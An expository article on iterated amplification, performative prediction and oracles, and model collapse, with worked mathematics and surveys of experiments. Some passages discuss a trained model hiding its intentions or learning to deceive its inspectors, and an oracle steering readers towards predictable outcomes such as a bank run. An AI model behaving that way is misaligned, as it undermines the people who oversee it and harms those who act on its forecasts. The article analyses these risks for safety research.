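Other loops give equations that have already come up. If H puts the same yes-or-no question to three copies and takes the majority answer, whether training ends at yes or at no depends on the starting point. If H asks a copy and then says the opposite, no definite answer is a fixed point. If H answers from personal judgement only one time in ten and otherwise repeats the copy's reply, that judgement is still the only fixed point.

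In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, a reader raised a more troubling case, a "universal answer" that brainwashes anyone who reads it into giving the same answer. If H always consults M before replying, a model that gives this answer to every question satisfies the equation. Christiano agreed that HCH isn't uniquely defined when questions can lead back to themselves. He added that somebody would have to rule out a bad solution, and that he wouldn't count on a method to find the right one by itself.

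Commenters suggested two remedies: H could ask only questions that are smaller than the original in some definite sense, or pass along a count of how many times the problem has already been divided. A strict version gives each question a budget. H may ask only questions with a lower budget, and must answer alone when the budget is zero. Every question then has a finite depth, so the equation has one solution. Exact training also can't introduce the universal answer unless somebody in the tree composes it. However, a budget may run out before the problem becomes easy. The honest reply at the bottom is then "I don't know", and the people above have to work with that.

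### How errors grow

Real training rounds aren't exact. Let ε be the chance that M fails to reproduce the answer H would have given with its help, and let H ask b subquestions each time. If H's answer is right whenever all the subanswers are, an answer at depth d can be wrong only because M imitated badly or because a subanswer was wrong. The error rate e at each depth therefore satisfies

e_d ≤ ε + b·e_{d−1}

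With two subquestions per answer and five levels of subquestions below the original question, the tree contains 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 answers. If each has a 0.1 per cent chance of a new error, the original answer is wrong at most 6.3 per cent of the time. With ten levels, the tree has 2,047 answers and the bound exceeds 100 per cent, so it no longer limits how often the original answer is wrong. Lowering the bound to 6.3 per cent would require an error rate of about 0.003 per cent per answer.

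The rate ε has to hold for the subquestions H asks. A model can be wrong 0.1 per cent of the time across its training questions but far more often on a rare kind of question that H relies on.

However, the bound assumes that one wrong subanswer always spoils the result, and H may notice that a reply makes no sense. If r is the chance that a change in one subanswer changes H's final answer, the growth factor is br instead of b. With b = 2 and r = 0.4, the error never exceeds ε/(1 − 0.8) at any depth, which is 0.5 per cent when ε = 0.1 per cent. When br stays below 1 for every question, amplification is a contraction, and even questions that lead back to themselves have only one answer. In the majority vote among three copies, br can exceed 1. If each copy is about equally likely to say yes or no, a change in one vote changes the outcome half the time, so br = 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and training moves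 away from the even split.

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, measured how errors build up over many rounds of a simpler procedure. The model answers problems slightly harder than those it has trained on, without splitting them, then trains on its own answers. They first trained a small model on two million correctly labelled additions of up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. Each round then added 50,000 sums one digit longer than the previous longest, labelled with the model's own answers. The model stayed almost perfect up to 100 digits, about 84 rounds later.

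The same procedure failed for multiplication and for finding paths through mazes. Wrong answers entered the training data and made the next round's answers worse, setting off what Lee and colleagues call an "error avalanche". Filtering the answers by length and by majority vote, neither of which uses the correct answers, prevented it. The addition result shows that imitation errors can stay negligible over dozens of rounds, but these tasks have exact rules that a network can learn completely, and the procedure still failed on the harder ones.

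### Checking every round, or analysing the end state

The case for amplification as a safety method began as an argument by induction. Suppose the model M₀ is safe and that H working with copies of a safe model is also safe. Then M₁, which learns to imitate that team, should be safe too. Before M₁ helps train anything, H and copies of M₀ inspect it. If it passes, M₁ takes over as the assistant, M₂ learns from the new team, and so on. In Hubinger's version, the overseers inspect the model each time its target changes, using adversarial attacks and tools for examining the network's internal workings, known as transparency tools.

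This works only if amplification preserves safety. A model may behave well only because it is too weak to do harm, and its good behaviour then gives no assurance that a large team of copies or a stronger successor will behave well. So a safe model must also judge the next model well, including whether that model will judge its own successor well, which is much harder to establish than good behaviour.

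The inspection also has to catch whatever imitation gets wrong. Training lowers the average error, so M₁ can match its teachers almost everywhere and still behave badly on rare inputs. Hubinger notes that the overseers are always at least as strong as the teachers whose answers the model learned from. However, the model may become stronger than its teachers by compressing what they do, and even a weaker model might hide its intentions. The inspection comes after a stretch of training, by which time the model may already have learned to deceive. Small risks also add up over many rounds. If each round independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving safety, the chance that safety survives is about 90 per cent after a hundred rounds and 37 per cent after a thousand.

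The induction needs separate rounds. When everything trains at once, there is no finished M₁ to inspect before it influences M₂. The designer has to argue instead that training settles where M = Amplify(H, M), that HCH is the only solution, and that M is therefore as safe as a tree of people answering questions. Hubinger finds this hopeful because the limit consists entirely of humans, whose behaviour the designer can influence. He also lists the worry that those humans might accidentally or deliberately carry out a harmful policy. Christiano saw a tension, since more guarded humans would make the system safer but less capable.

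This second argument must assume that the solution is unique, that training finds it, and that a model which nearly satisfies the equation is close to one that satisfies it exactly. The last assumption is the fixed-point version of the claim that errors don't accumulate. In the five-level tree, a mismatch of 0.1 per cent between M and Amplify(H, M) can mean a 6.3 per cent difference from HCH, and on a question that H just passes along, M can give any answer with no mismatch. The equation also doesn't describe the models before training settles, or how M arrives at its answers. Christiano and colleagues expect the trained model to discard the decomposition and possibly solve the task in a completely different way. A model could then agree with HCH on every training question without reasoning like a tree of people.

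A designer can choose a position between the two by freezing the copy of M that answers subquestions, as reinforcement learning does with a target network, and inspecting the model before each refresh. This restores the rounds but slows learning.

Hubinger mentions that a trained model could also depart from HCH if it chose its answers for their consequences. Such a model might give H simpler and less useful subanswers to make H's final answer easier to predict. A stop-gradient keeps this incentive out of the update rule, but a model that had learned to plan for low future loss would still have it. Hubinger therefore suggests checking that the model is myopic, meaning that it chooses each output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH, and ignores the output's effects.

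### AlphaGo Zero has a score to learn from

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, follows a similar cycle. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. A tree search uses these suggestions to explore how the game might continue, and usually finds better moves than the network's first choice. The network then trains to predict the search's choices and the winner. Christiano's post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* describes this as convergence towards a fixed point of an operator that improves the policy. At that point the search no longer changes the network's move probabilities. In amplification, H and the copies of M take the place of the search.

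Self-play in Go has an external check that amplification lacks, because every game ends and the rules determine the winner, even if both sides have played at random. If the network wrongly evaluates a lost position as won, self-play from that position will produce defeats, and the network trains on them. In the transit example, no such result arrives, or it arrives ten years later, so the only standard for a good answer is the one implicit in how H splits the question and combines the replies. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) says that expert iteration, the family of methods that includes AlphaGo Zero, reinforces an existing training signal, while amplification builds one from scratch. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable, and he gave this as part of the motivation for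 testing amplification in experiments.

Amplification does have an anchor when every question has finite depth, though a weaker one. The answers that H gives without help play the same role as the final score in Go, and all harder answers depend on them. Each new game of Go can correct the network's evaluation of a position at any stage. But in amplification, if H combines correct subanswers badly, the mistake becomes part of the target, and further training only makes M reproduce it more faithfully.

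### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested whether training on answers produced with the model's own help is stable. They chose five tasks with known solutions and replaced the human with a program that splits each question by a fixed rule. They never gave the model the correct answers to the full questions.

| Task | What the model has to answer | How the program H splits it | Queries to H |
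|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where x ends up after k applications of a permutation of 64 items | Apply half the steps twice, plus one more if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined in terms of others | Look up the definition and evaluate the variables in it | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all strings that match a pattern | Replace the first wildcard with 0, then with 1, and add | 10,000 |
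| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | Find the first step, ask for the distance from there and add 1 | 24,000 |
| Union find | The label that belongs to a point's connected group | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask for its label | 20,000 |

To avoid consulting H for every training example, they trained a second model, H′, to imitate H's choice of subquestions and final answers. H′ and copies of M then produced the training data for M. H′ needed continual retraining because the subanswers it received changed as M improved. All of this ran in parallel, so the experiments belong to the case where everything trains at once. The subquestions were answered by a copy of M whose parameters were a running average over about a thousand batches, a technique also used in deep reinforcement learning. Early trials suggested that the averaging made training more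 stable.

H could also ask primitive questions, such as where a single application of the permutation sends x. H immediately received the correct answers to these instead of M's answers, so the procedure was grounded in the facts of each problem.

Amplification learned all five tasks and was at worst modestly slower to learn than supervised training on the correct answers. It took about twice as much computation per question. Supervised training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only the thousands of queries to H in the table, because splitting a question is much simpler to learn than answering it.

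In the permutation powering experiments, errors passed up the levels as the recurrence predicts. M was always less accurate than H′ with M's help, since it was imitating that combination. At each depth, the combination was slightly less accurate than M was one level below, since it needed several correct subanswers. The largest powers, from 32 to 63, have five levels with two subquestions each. Since the bottom level relies only on primitive questions, a tree contains at most 31 learned answers, so an error rate of 0.1 per cent per answer would give a total error rate of at most 3.1 per cent. With only five levels, good imitation can keep the total small, but the experiments don't test much greater depths.

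The shortest-path task is particularly informative because its questions lead back to themselves. To find the first step from x to y, the program H asks M that very question. It then obtains a second candidate, half the time from M and half the time by picking a random neighbour of x. It discards any candidate that isn't really next to x and keeps the one that M considers closer to the destination. A fixed point can therefore use only first steps that M considers the best available, and its distances must satisfy

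distance(x, y) = 1 + the smallest distance(z, y) over neighbours z of x

unless x and y are adjacent, when the distance is 1. If y is reachable and all distances are positive whole numbers, only the true distances satisfy this. Following the best neighbour lowers the distance by 1 each time, so the chain has to end next to y, and the claimed distance is the length of a real path. No real path can be shorter, because the equation never lets the distance rise by more than 1 for each step away from y. So a circular question can still have a unique answer if H compares alternatives and checks them against facts. This reasoning covers exact solutions and doesn't show that training must find them, but in the experiment it did.

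Christiano and colleagues acknowledged the simplifications in their experiments. The experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real problems, or whether a model could learn how they do it. The tasks had checkable answers, although the method is meant for tasks without them. M learned by imitation, while many important applications would probably use a learned reward. The initial distribution of questions already covered all the subquestions, which a designer would normally have to arrange. OpenAI described the idea as in its "very early stages" and said it planned to involve real humans later.

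### Recursive decomposition with language models

Amplification can't improve M unless H and several copies of M together do better than one copy alone. Language models now allow more realistic tests of that assumption, but most of these tests don't update the weights, so they examine only one application of Amplify.

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long prompt as a variable in a programming environment. A model then writes code that splits the prompt and calls language models on the pieces, so the model also does H's job. On 20 queries that require comparing pairs of entries across a long text, GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. It scored 43.9 with the programming environment but no further calls, and 58.0, 65.5 and 76.0 with one, two and three levels of calls. A weaker model, Qwen3-Coder, gained little or nothing from depth on these queries (23.1,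 19.0 and 21.1). On a related task that requires labelling and counting entries, its score fell from 48.0 with one level to 32.0 with three, though it improved on a document-search task. Zhang and colleagues attribute its worse average at greater depth to mistakes in its code that recurred in deeper calls. Recursion can therefore help a reliable model and harm an unreliable one, as expected if the growth factor br depends on the model.

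How a problem is split also matters. On a benchmark of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7 per cent, the recursive version 50.6 per cent, and the recursive version with hints about how to split the problems 65.6 per cent. In mathematics, recursion without hints lowered the score from 26.0 to 5.6 per cent, and adding hints raised it to 32.0 per cent. In amplification, H is supposed to supply the knowledge of how to split problems.

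Other attempts were less successful. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One level of calls helped on complex tasks but hurt on simple retrieval, and a second level made performance much worse because the models made redundant calls and stopped following the required format. In *DAR* (2026), which compares ways of applying written rules to cases, a recursive set-up cut GPT-5.1's accuracy on airline cases from 0.863 to 0.125. On a yes-or-no task, it made little difference to GPT-5.1 and raised Qwen3-Coder's accuracy from 0.591 to 0.697. Extra copies of the model can therefore make answers much worse, and a model trained on those answers would learn to be worse too. The results come from particular prompts and limits on the number of calls, so they don't establish that the airline cases are hard to decompose.

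Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, trained models on the same worked solutions presented in two ways. One model read the entire record of the computation. The other saw each subproblem in isolation and passed back only its answer. Given enough data, both did well on problems like those in training. On problems only modestly longer, the first model's accuracy collapsed, while the second stayed accurate. The full record had allowed shortcuts, such as copying an earlier result that happened to equal the final answer throughout training. Yang and colleagues prove that a model can predict such records perfectly and still be unable to solve a subproblem by itself. Amplification also puts each subquestion to a separate copy, so M can't take this shortcut. But Yang and colleagues keep the recursion when they use the model, whereas amplification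 trains M to answer in one go, and their result doesn't show that this last step generalises.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans and deceptive answers. In one condition, Gemini split each task into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about, and the raters edited these, completed the rest and reviewed the result. The accuracy of three-person committees rose from 62.5 to 64.5 per cent, but on the questions that Gemini got wrong alone, it fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. Shi and colleagues caution that these are comparisons between conditions, not measured causal effects. The division of labour also differed from that in amplification, because the model chose the subtasks and, on one dataset, had already answered 96 per cent of them. Still, the drop matters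 for the error bound, which depends most on r. H keeps r low by noticing wrong subanswers, and in this study the raters who received the model's help corrected fewer of its mistakes.

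## What does a predictor converge to when its predictions change the outcome?

In amplification, a model influences its own targets through the person who consults it. A public forecast can also influence the outcome it predicts, through the people who read it. If a newspaper reports that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money, which makes the bank more likely to fail. Perdomo and colleagues call such predictions performative, and most of the theory about retraining a model on outcomes it has influenced builds on their work.

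They distinguish two properties of a model. A *performatively stable* model is a fixed point, which means that it is already the best fit to the data it produces when deployed. A *performatively optimal* model minimises L(θ, θ), so it has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that it produces itself. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is much easier to check, because a designer can deploy one model, retrain it on the resulting data and see whether it changes. To check optimality, the designer would have to know what data every other model would have produced.

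### A forecast that changes its own odds

Suppose a forecaster announces that an event has probability p, and the announcement makes the event happen with probability

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p

Full retraining replaces each announcement with the frequency observed after it. If the first announcement is 0, the next four are 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375, and each round halves the distance to 0.4. An announcement of 0.4 is accurate because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

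If the event's probability is q, the expected squared error of announcing p is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term measures how inaccurate the forecast is, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. Substituting q = 0.2 + 0.5p cancels the p² terms and leaves 0.2 + 0.1p.

| Announcement | Probability of the event | Inaccuracy, (p − q)² | Unpredictability, q(1 − q) | Expected squared error |
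|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The stable forecast is therefore 0.4, and the optimal one is 0, even though the event then happens with probability 0.2. This gap adds 0.04 to the squared error, but an event with probability 0.2 is easier to predict than one with probability 0.4, which reduces the error by 0.08. Retraining from 0 brings the forecast closer to the event's actual probability in every round, but its squared error rises from 0.20 towards 0.24.

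### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that full retraining converges under a condition on three constants:

- γ measures how sharply the loss curves. Moving the parameters a distance d from the best fit raises the loss by at least ½γd².
- β measures how strongly the data pull on the model. Moving a data point by d changes the gradient of the loss by at most βd, and so does moving the parameters by d.
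- ε measures how strongly the model influences the data. Changing the parameters by d shifts the distribution of the data by at most εd. The unit here is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into another.

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and full retraining converges to it from any starting point.

If the deployed model changes by a distance d, the data shift by at most εd, so the gradient at the old best fit changes by at most βεd. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, the best fit has to move by at most βεd/γ to cancel that change. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, so retraining is a contraction when this factor is below 1.

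If the forecaster's loss is ½(p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, then β and γ are both 1. Changing the announcement by d changes the event's probability by 0.5d, so ε = 0.5. The factor is therefore 0.5, which matches the halving in the example.

At ε = γ/β the factor reaches 1, and convergence is no longer guaranteed. Perdomo and colleagues show that, for any β and γ, retraining can fail to converge at or above this threshold. The earlier rule T(p) = 1 − p is exactly at the threshold, and it makes the forecaster alternate forever. However, the condition depends only on the strength of the response, not its direction, so small stop-gradient steps can still converge above the threshold if the event moves in the opposite direction to the announcement, as they did for the linear target with a = −2.

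The theorem for single gradient steps has an even stricter condition, requiring ε to be somewhat below ½ when β = γ = 1. This narrowly excludes the worked example, although small steps converge there too. Training may still converge after crossing one of these thresholds, but the corresponding theorem no longer guarantees it.

The condition on γ is more surprising. With an ordinary loss, a lack of curvature only slows training down, but here it can prevent convergence even if the model has almost no influence on the data. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a loss βyθ, where θ lies between −1 and 1 and the data point y equals ε times the deployed θ. If the deployed θ is positive, y is positive and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying −1 makes y negative, so the next minimum is at θ = 1. For any ε above zero, retraining alternates between −1 and 1 and never reaches the only stable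 model, θ = 0, unless it starts there. This happens because the loss is linear in θ, so its minimum jumps from one end of the range to the other whenever its slope changes sign.

A penalty of ½γθ² supplies the missing curvature, and retraining converges if γ is larger than εβ. But Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, warn against using this penalty for probability forecasts. It would reward misreporting even when the forecast doesn't influence the outcome.

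With finite data, each round also adds sampling noise. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) works out how this noise accumulates when retraining is a contraction. Errors from earlier rounds carry over, reduced by the same factors that make retraining converge. For the forecaster, 1,000 observed outcomes give a standard error of about 0.0155 in a single round at 0.4. After many rounds, the inherited errors raise it to about 0.018. The accumulated noise is therefore small in this example, but it would be much larger if the contraction factor were close to 1.

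### The distance between stable and optimal models

When the influence is weak, a stable model is also close to optimal. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model θ_S and every optimal model θ_O satisfy

‖θ_O − θ_S‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ

where L limits how fast the loss changes when a data point moves. This requires γ to be positive but doesn't require ε to be below γ/β.

For the forecaster, L = 1, γ = 1 and ε = 0.5, so the bound is 1, which is uninformative because any two probabilities are within 1 of each other. The actual distance is 0.4. If the announcement had a tenth of the influence and the stable forecast were still 0.4, the bound would be 0.1 and the actual distance about 0.006. The theorem therefore guarantees that the stable and optimal forecasts are close mainly when predictions have little effect on the outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that stable and optimal models can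 be far apart even for simple responses, and that retraining is then provably the wrong method for minimizing loss.

Whether to aim for the lowest loss depends on the application. A bank that loses money on every wrong prediction has a reason to consider how its predictions change the outcome. A reader who wants to know how likely an event is would prefer a true prediction of 0.4 to a false prediction of 0, even though the false one has a lower loss.

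### Neural networks and real populations

A neural network's loss is rarely convex in its parameters, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Mofakhami and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring everything in terms of predictions, as described earlier. Squared error is strongly convex in the predictions even when the parameters enter in a complicated way. Their condition for a convex set of functions is

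√(Cε) M/γ < 1

Here M limits the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the predictions, and C limits how much rarer the model can make any kind of data point. ε now limits how much the data can change for a given change in the predictions, using a stricter measure of distance between data distributions. Mofakhami and colleagues show that this stricter measure is necessary, because with the earth mover's distance, retraining can alternate between two models however small ε is.

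They tested the idea on real credit records with a simulated reaction. The model rejects an applicant with probability equal to the predicted risk plus a constant δ, and a rejected applicant returns with new values for the features that are easy to change, such as the number of open credit lines. For this reaction, the condition becomes δ > 0.5, or about δ > 0.67 for a network whose set of functions isn't convex. For such a network, retraining is guaranteed only to approach a neighbourhood of the stable predictions, which shrinks as the network's ability to fit the data improves.

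Small networks with one hidden layer behaved as predicted at δ = 0.7 and δ = 0.9. But at δ = 0.7 every applicant has at least a 70 per cent chance of rejection, so the model can change that chance by at most 30 percentage points. So the guarantee extends to neural networks, but in this test it still covers only models with limited influence.

Another extension drops the requirement of finding the best fit. According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, Li and Wai showed that stochastic gradient training with a smooth, non-convex loss reaches points where the first-slot gradient is small, so these points approximately satisfy the weaker, first-order condition.

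Evidence from real deployments is scarce. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that borrowers may take years to change their finances, and that each deployment reveals the response to only one model. Most experiments therefore combine a real dataset with a programmed reaction. In Perdomo and colleagues' credit simulation, for example, applicants changed their features to lower their predicted risk. Such tests can check the mathematics but can't measure how strongly real people respond.

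Slow responses also break the assumption that a model always produces the same data, because the data depend on earlier models too. Kehrenberg and colleagues report that Brown and colleagues extended the theorem to this case. Under similar conditions, retraining converges to a model and a distribution that each leave the other unchanged.

### Why proper scoring rules can reward inaccurate forecasts

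The gap between stable and optimal forecasts matters in AI alignment because of a proposal to build *oracles*, AI systems that answer questions and make forecasts but don't act on goals of their own. An oracle might be safer than an AI system that acts in the world, but people will act on what it tells them. If training rewards the oracle for steering them towards predictable outcomes, it acquires a goal of its own.

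A proper scoring rule is a natural way to reward forecasts. It gives a score for each combination of forecast and outcome. The rule is strictly proper if reporting the true probabilities earns a higher expected score than any other report. Negative squared error is strictly proper, and so is the log probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, which language models are trained to maximise. The guarantee that true probabilities score best assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

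Oesterheld and colleagues show that without this assumption every strictly proper rule can fail. Choose any accurate forecast p* strictly between 0 and 1, and imagine first that whatever the oracle announces comes true. All forecasts are then accurate, but they don't all earn the same expected score, and some forecast p′ earns more than p*. Now let the event's probability be

f(p) = (1 − α)p + αp*

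with α small and positive. Only p* is accurate, but p′ is so nearly accurate that it keeps its advantage. The worked example has this form, with p* = 0.4 and α = 0.5.

This is typical. With squared error, the slope of L(p, p) at an accurate forecast is f′(p)(1 − 2p). The slope is zero only if the forecast is ½ or a small change in it doesn't affect the event's probability. Otherwise, the oracle can lower its error by moving away from the accurate forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that if the response f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, then with probability one no accurate forecast strictly inside the permitted range is optimal.

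How inaccurate the optimal forecast is depends on how strongly forecasts influence the outcome. For squared error and two outcomes, the difference between the announced and the actual probability is at most half the slope of f when f is a straight line. In the worked example, this limit is 0.25 and the difference is 0.2. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes with randomly generated linear responses. In the 948 cases that their program solved, the distance between the optimal forecast and the actual probabilities, each a list of five numbers, averaged 0.10. Random responses of this kind give forecasts considerable influence, so the result shows that large errors are possible but is little evidence of how often they occur in practice.

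If there are two outcomes and the slope of f has a known limit, a designer can make the error as small as they like by using a different scoring rule, in which the penalty for a misreport grows exponentially with p. When the slope is at most 0.5, a penalty that grows like e^(50p) keeps the error below 0.01. In the worked example, the best announcement is then 0.42, and the event has probability 0.41.

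But with this rule, a small misreport is penalized about 4,000 times as heavily near a probability of ⅔ as near ½. A human expert would need extremely uneven payments, and a model in training might learn to be accurate only where the penalties are large. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. For three or more outcomes, no rule gives the guarantee, and the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the influence when the influence is small.

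### Reaching accurate forecasts without rewarding influence

If no scoring rule removes the problem, a designer can change the update rule instead. Treutlein, Oesterheld and colleagues show in their companion post, *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Alignment Forum, January 2023), that a forecast is stable under a strictly proper scoring rule exactly when it is accurate. Retraining and stop-gradient steps therefore settle only at accurate forecasts, except in special cases such as the ends of the permitted range. As before, small steps that start near an accurate forecast converge to it if f has a slope below 1 there.

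They see two advantages in this. The forecasts are honest, so people can base decisions on them. And if several forecasts are accurate, the one that training reaches depends on the starting point and the details of the procedure, not on the forecasts' scores. They consider this safer than a choice made to serve a goal that may conflict with what people want.

Training on recorded outcomes gives a stop-gradient by default, but a designer can easily lose it. One way is to use a reinforcement learning algorithm that tries different announcements and makes the high-scoring ones more common. In the worked example, announcements near 0 have an average error of 0.20 and those near 0.4 have an average error of 0.24, so the algorithm learns to announce 0. It uses the same scoring rule and observed events as stop-gradient training, but it compares announcements by the results each one produces. Treutlein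 and colleagues note that policy gradients and learned estimates of each forecast's score both remove the stop-gradient.

Selection outside the training code can reintroduce the same pressure. If a company trains ten forecasters with stop-gradients and keeps the one with the best record, it selects for low L(θ, θ). The post describes an automated version, where a search over training settings favours those that earn the highest total score. So the argument holds only if there is a stop-gradient at every stage where forecasters are selected by score.

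Regret, a common way to judge forecasters over time, is similarly ambiguous. It measures how much better the best alternative would have done. Treutlein and colleagues score the alternative on the outcomes that followed the forecaster's own announcements, so low regret requires accuracy. They point out that other work on performative prediction uses the outcomes that the alternative's own announcements would have caused, in which case low regret requires performative optimality.

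As with amplification, a model may not learn what training rewards. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that even if training sets the right incentives, the trained model may pursue a different objective on new questions.

### An accurate forecast of a bank run

Accuracy doesn't make a forecast harmless. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI system announces the probability p of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The run then happens with probability

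f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Three announcements are accurate: 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The slope of f is about 0.4 at 0.1, 1.2 at 0.6 and 0.6 at 0.9, so training is stable at 0.1 and 0.9 and moves away from 0.6. Retraining that starts below 0.6 ends at 0.1, where the bank probably survives, and retraining that starts above 0.6 ends at 0.9, where the bank probably fails.

The predictor's expected squared error is also the same in both cases, 0.09, so we can't tell from its record which outcome is better for the bank's customers, whose interests aren't part of the loss.

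In this example, the result is worse when the objective counts the prediction's influence on the outcome. The expected squared error is lowest, at 0.054, when the oracle predicts a run with certainty (p = 1), because the run then happens with probability 0.946. An oracle that optimises its score would therefore cause the run from any starting point, whereas a stop-gradient oracle causes it only if training starts above 0.6. This supports Treutlein and colleagues' preference for stop-gradients, but the safety of the result still depends on the starting point.

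A designer who starts with ordinary historical data, in which runs are rare, might expect the forecast to settle at 0.1. Data from a financial crisis could put the first forecast above 0.6, from where training tends towards 0.9. Chance can also move a forecast across the 0.6 boundary if it is close enough. From 0.65, a round of retraining on 100 outcomes has roughly a one-in-ten chance of producing a forecast below 0.6, after which training tends towards 0.1.

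Treutlein and colleagues accept that an oracle with a stop-gradient may still find a harmful fixed point. They consider such an oracle safer if there is only one accurate forecast and it is harmless, or if an arbitrarily chosen one is likely to be harmless. If the forecast is a single probability, a designer who knows f can check this by graphing f. But if the oracle writes a page about next year's politics, nobody can list the pages that would come true if people read them.

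### Training on forecasts that nobody saw

A more direct remedy is to remove the prediction's influence on the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues note that most earlier work on oracles took this approach, for example by asking for predictions about a counterfactual world that the oracle cannot affect. In one version, which the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong calls a counterfactual oracle, a random device occasionally hides the forecast from everyone. The system trains only on those cases, by comparing the hidden forecast with the outcome, and publishes its other forecasts.

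A hidden forecast can't affect the outcome it predicts. The training target is therefore an anchor, and the loss is an ordinary one with no second slot. This holds even without a stop-gradient. A reinforcement learning algorithm, for example, gains nothing by forecasting 0 to make an event less likely, because nobody sees the forecasts that count towards its score.

The drawback is that the oracle learns to predict what would happen if its forecast were not published. Suppose the event in the worked example has probability 0.3 without a published forecast. The oracle learns to predict 0.3, but publishing that forecast raises the probability to 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35. The forecast is then wrong by 0.05, and the error would be larger for an event that responds more strongly to the forecast. Readers have to interpret the forecast as the probability the event would have had if no forecast had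 been published.

Sometimes the reader needs a forecast of what would happen if nobody acted on it. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe school districts in the United States that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. Suppose a student has a 50 per cent chance of graduating without help and 90 per cent with it, and the school helps anyone whose forecast is below 70 per cent. No forecast is accurate, because any forecast below 70 per cent brings help and makes the chance 90 per cent, while any other forecast brings no help and makes it 50. With repeated retraining, such students would get help only in alternate rounds. Training on cases where the forecast was hidden from the school gives 50 per cent every time, so the school knows whom to help.

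However, the school has to withhold help from the students whose forecasts it hides. Hiding the forecasts of 50 such students would mean about 20 fewer graduates. Hiding a medical or financial warning may do the most harm to the people who need it most. A designer can't avoid this by hiding only unimportant forecasts, since the oracle would then have no training data on the important ones.

Hidden cases also provide little data. If the device hides one forecast in a hundred, 10,000 questions yield 100 outcomes to train on, and the standard error of an estimated frequency is ten times as large as it would be with all 10,000 outcomes. Hiding more forecasts speeds up learning but makes the oracle less useful in the meantime.

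The forecast must also have no influence on the outcome. If the oracle published a similar forecast yesterday, readers may still be acting on it when today's hidden case is scored. The outcome then depends on the model again, through an earlier version of it or its answer to a different question. The method would have to hide all related forecasts together, and for a widely used oracle these might be most of what it publishes.

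Another option is to vary the published forecasts and learn how people respond. In the worked example, announcing 0 to some groups and 1 to others would show event probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7. If the designer knows that the response is linear, these two values determine it, and the designer can calculate the accurate forecast of 0.4 without retraining. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that some such variation is usually necessary because a single model gives only one prediction for each input, so its data don't show what a different prediction would have caused. But the designer would be knowingly publishing false forecasts, and readers who discovered this might stop responding as they did in the experiment.

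## What happens when a model is trained repeatedly on its own outputs?

Unlike a forecaster, which trains on real events even when it influences them, a generative model (one that produces text or images) can train on its own outputs. Nothing outside the model then corrects its mistakes. Developers sometimes do this deliberately to get more data, and sometimes by accident when they collect data from the web, which contains a growing amount of material from earlier models. Repeated rounds of such training can lead to a cumulative loss of quality or variety, called *model collapse*.

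### Copying from a finite sample

As described earlier, exact self-imitation leaves a model unchanged. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) concludes that any improvement has to come from something else, such as a proof checker or the rules of a game.

Real training uses a finite sample, whose frequencies differ slightly from the model's probabilities. Suppose a model chooses among a few fixed answers. Each round draws N answers from the model and uses their frequencies as its new probabilities. One measure of variety is the chance that two independent answers differ. Zenil and colleagues show that each round multiplies the expected value of this chance by 1 − 1/N. For two equally likely answers and N = 100, this expected value falls from 50 per cent to 49.5 per cent after one round and to about 18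 per cent after a hundred.

The sampling errors don't favour either answer, but they accumulate because each round trains the model to match the previous round's samples, errors included. Eventually only one answer is left. Rare answers tend to disappear first. An answer with a probability of 1 per cent has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in 100 samples, and once its probability falls to zero it can't return.

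### Refitting a Gaussian

Much of the theory of model collapse uses a Gaussian distribution as the model. Each round draws n samples from the current Gaussian and fits a new Gaussian to them by maximum likelihood. The new mean is the average of the samples, and the new variance is their average squared distance from that mean.

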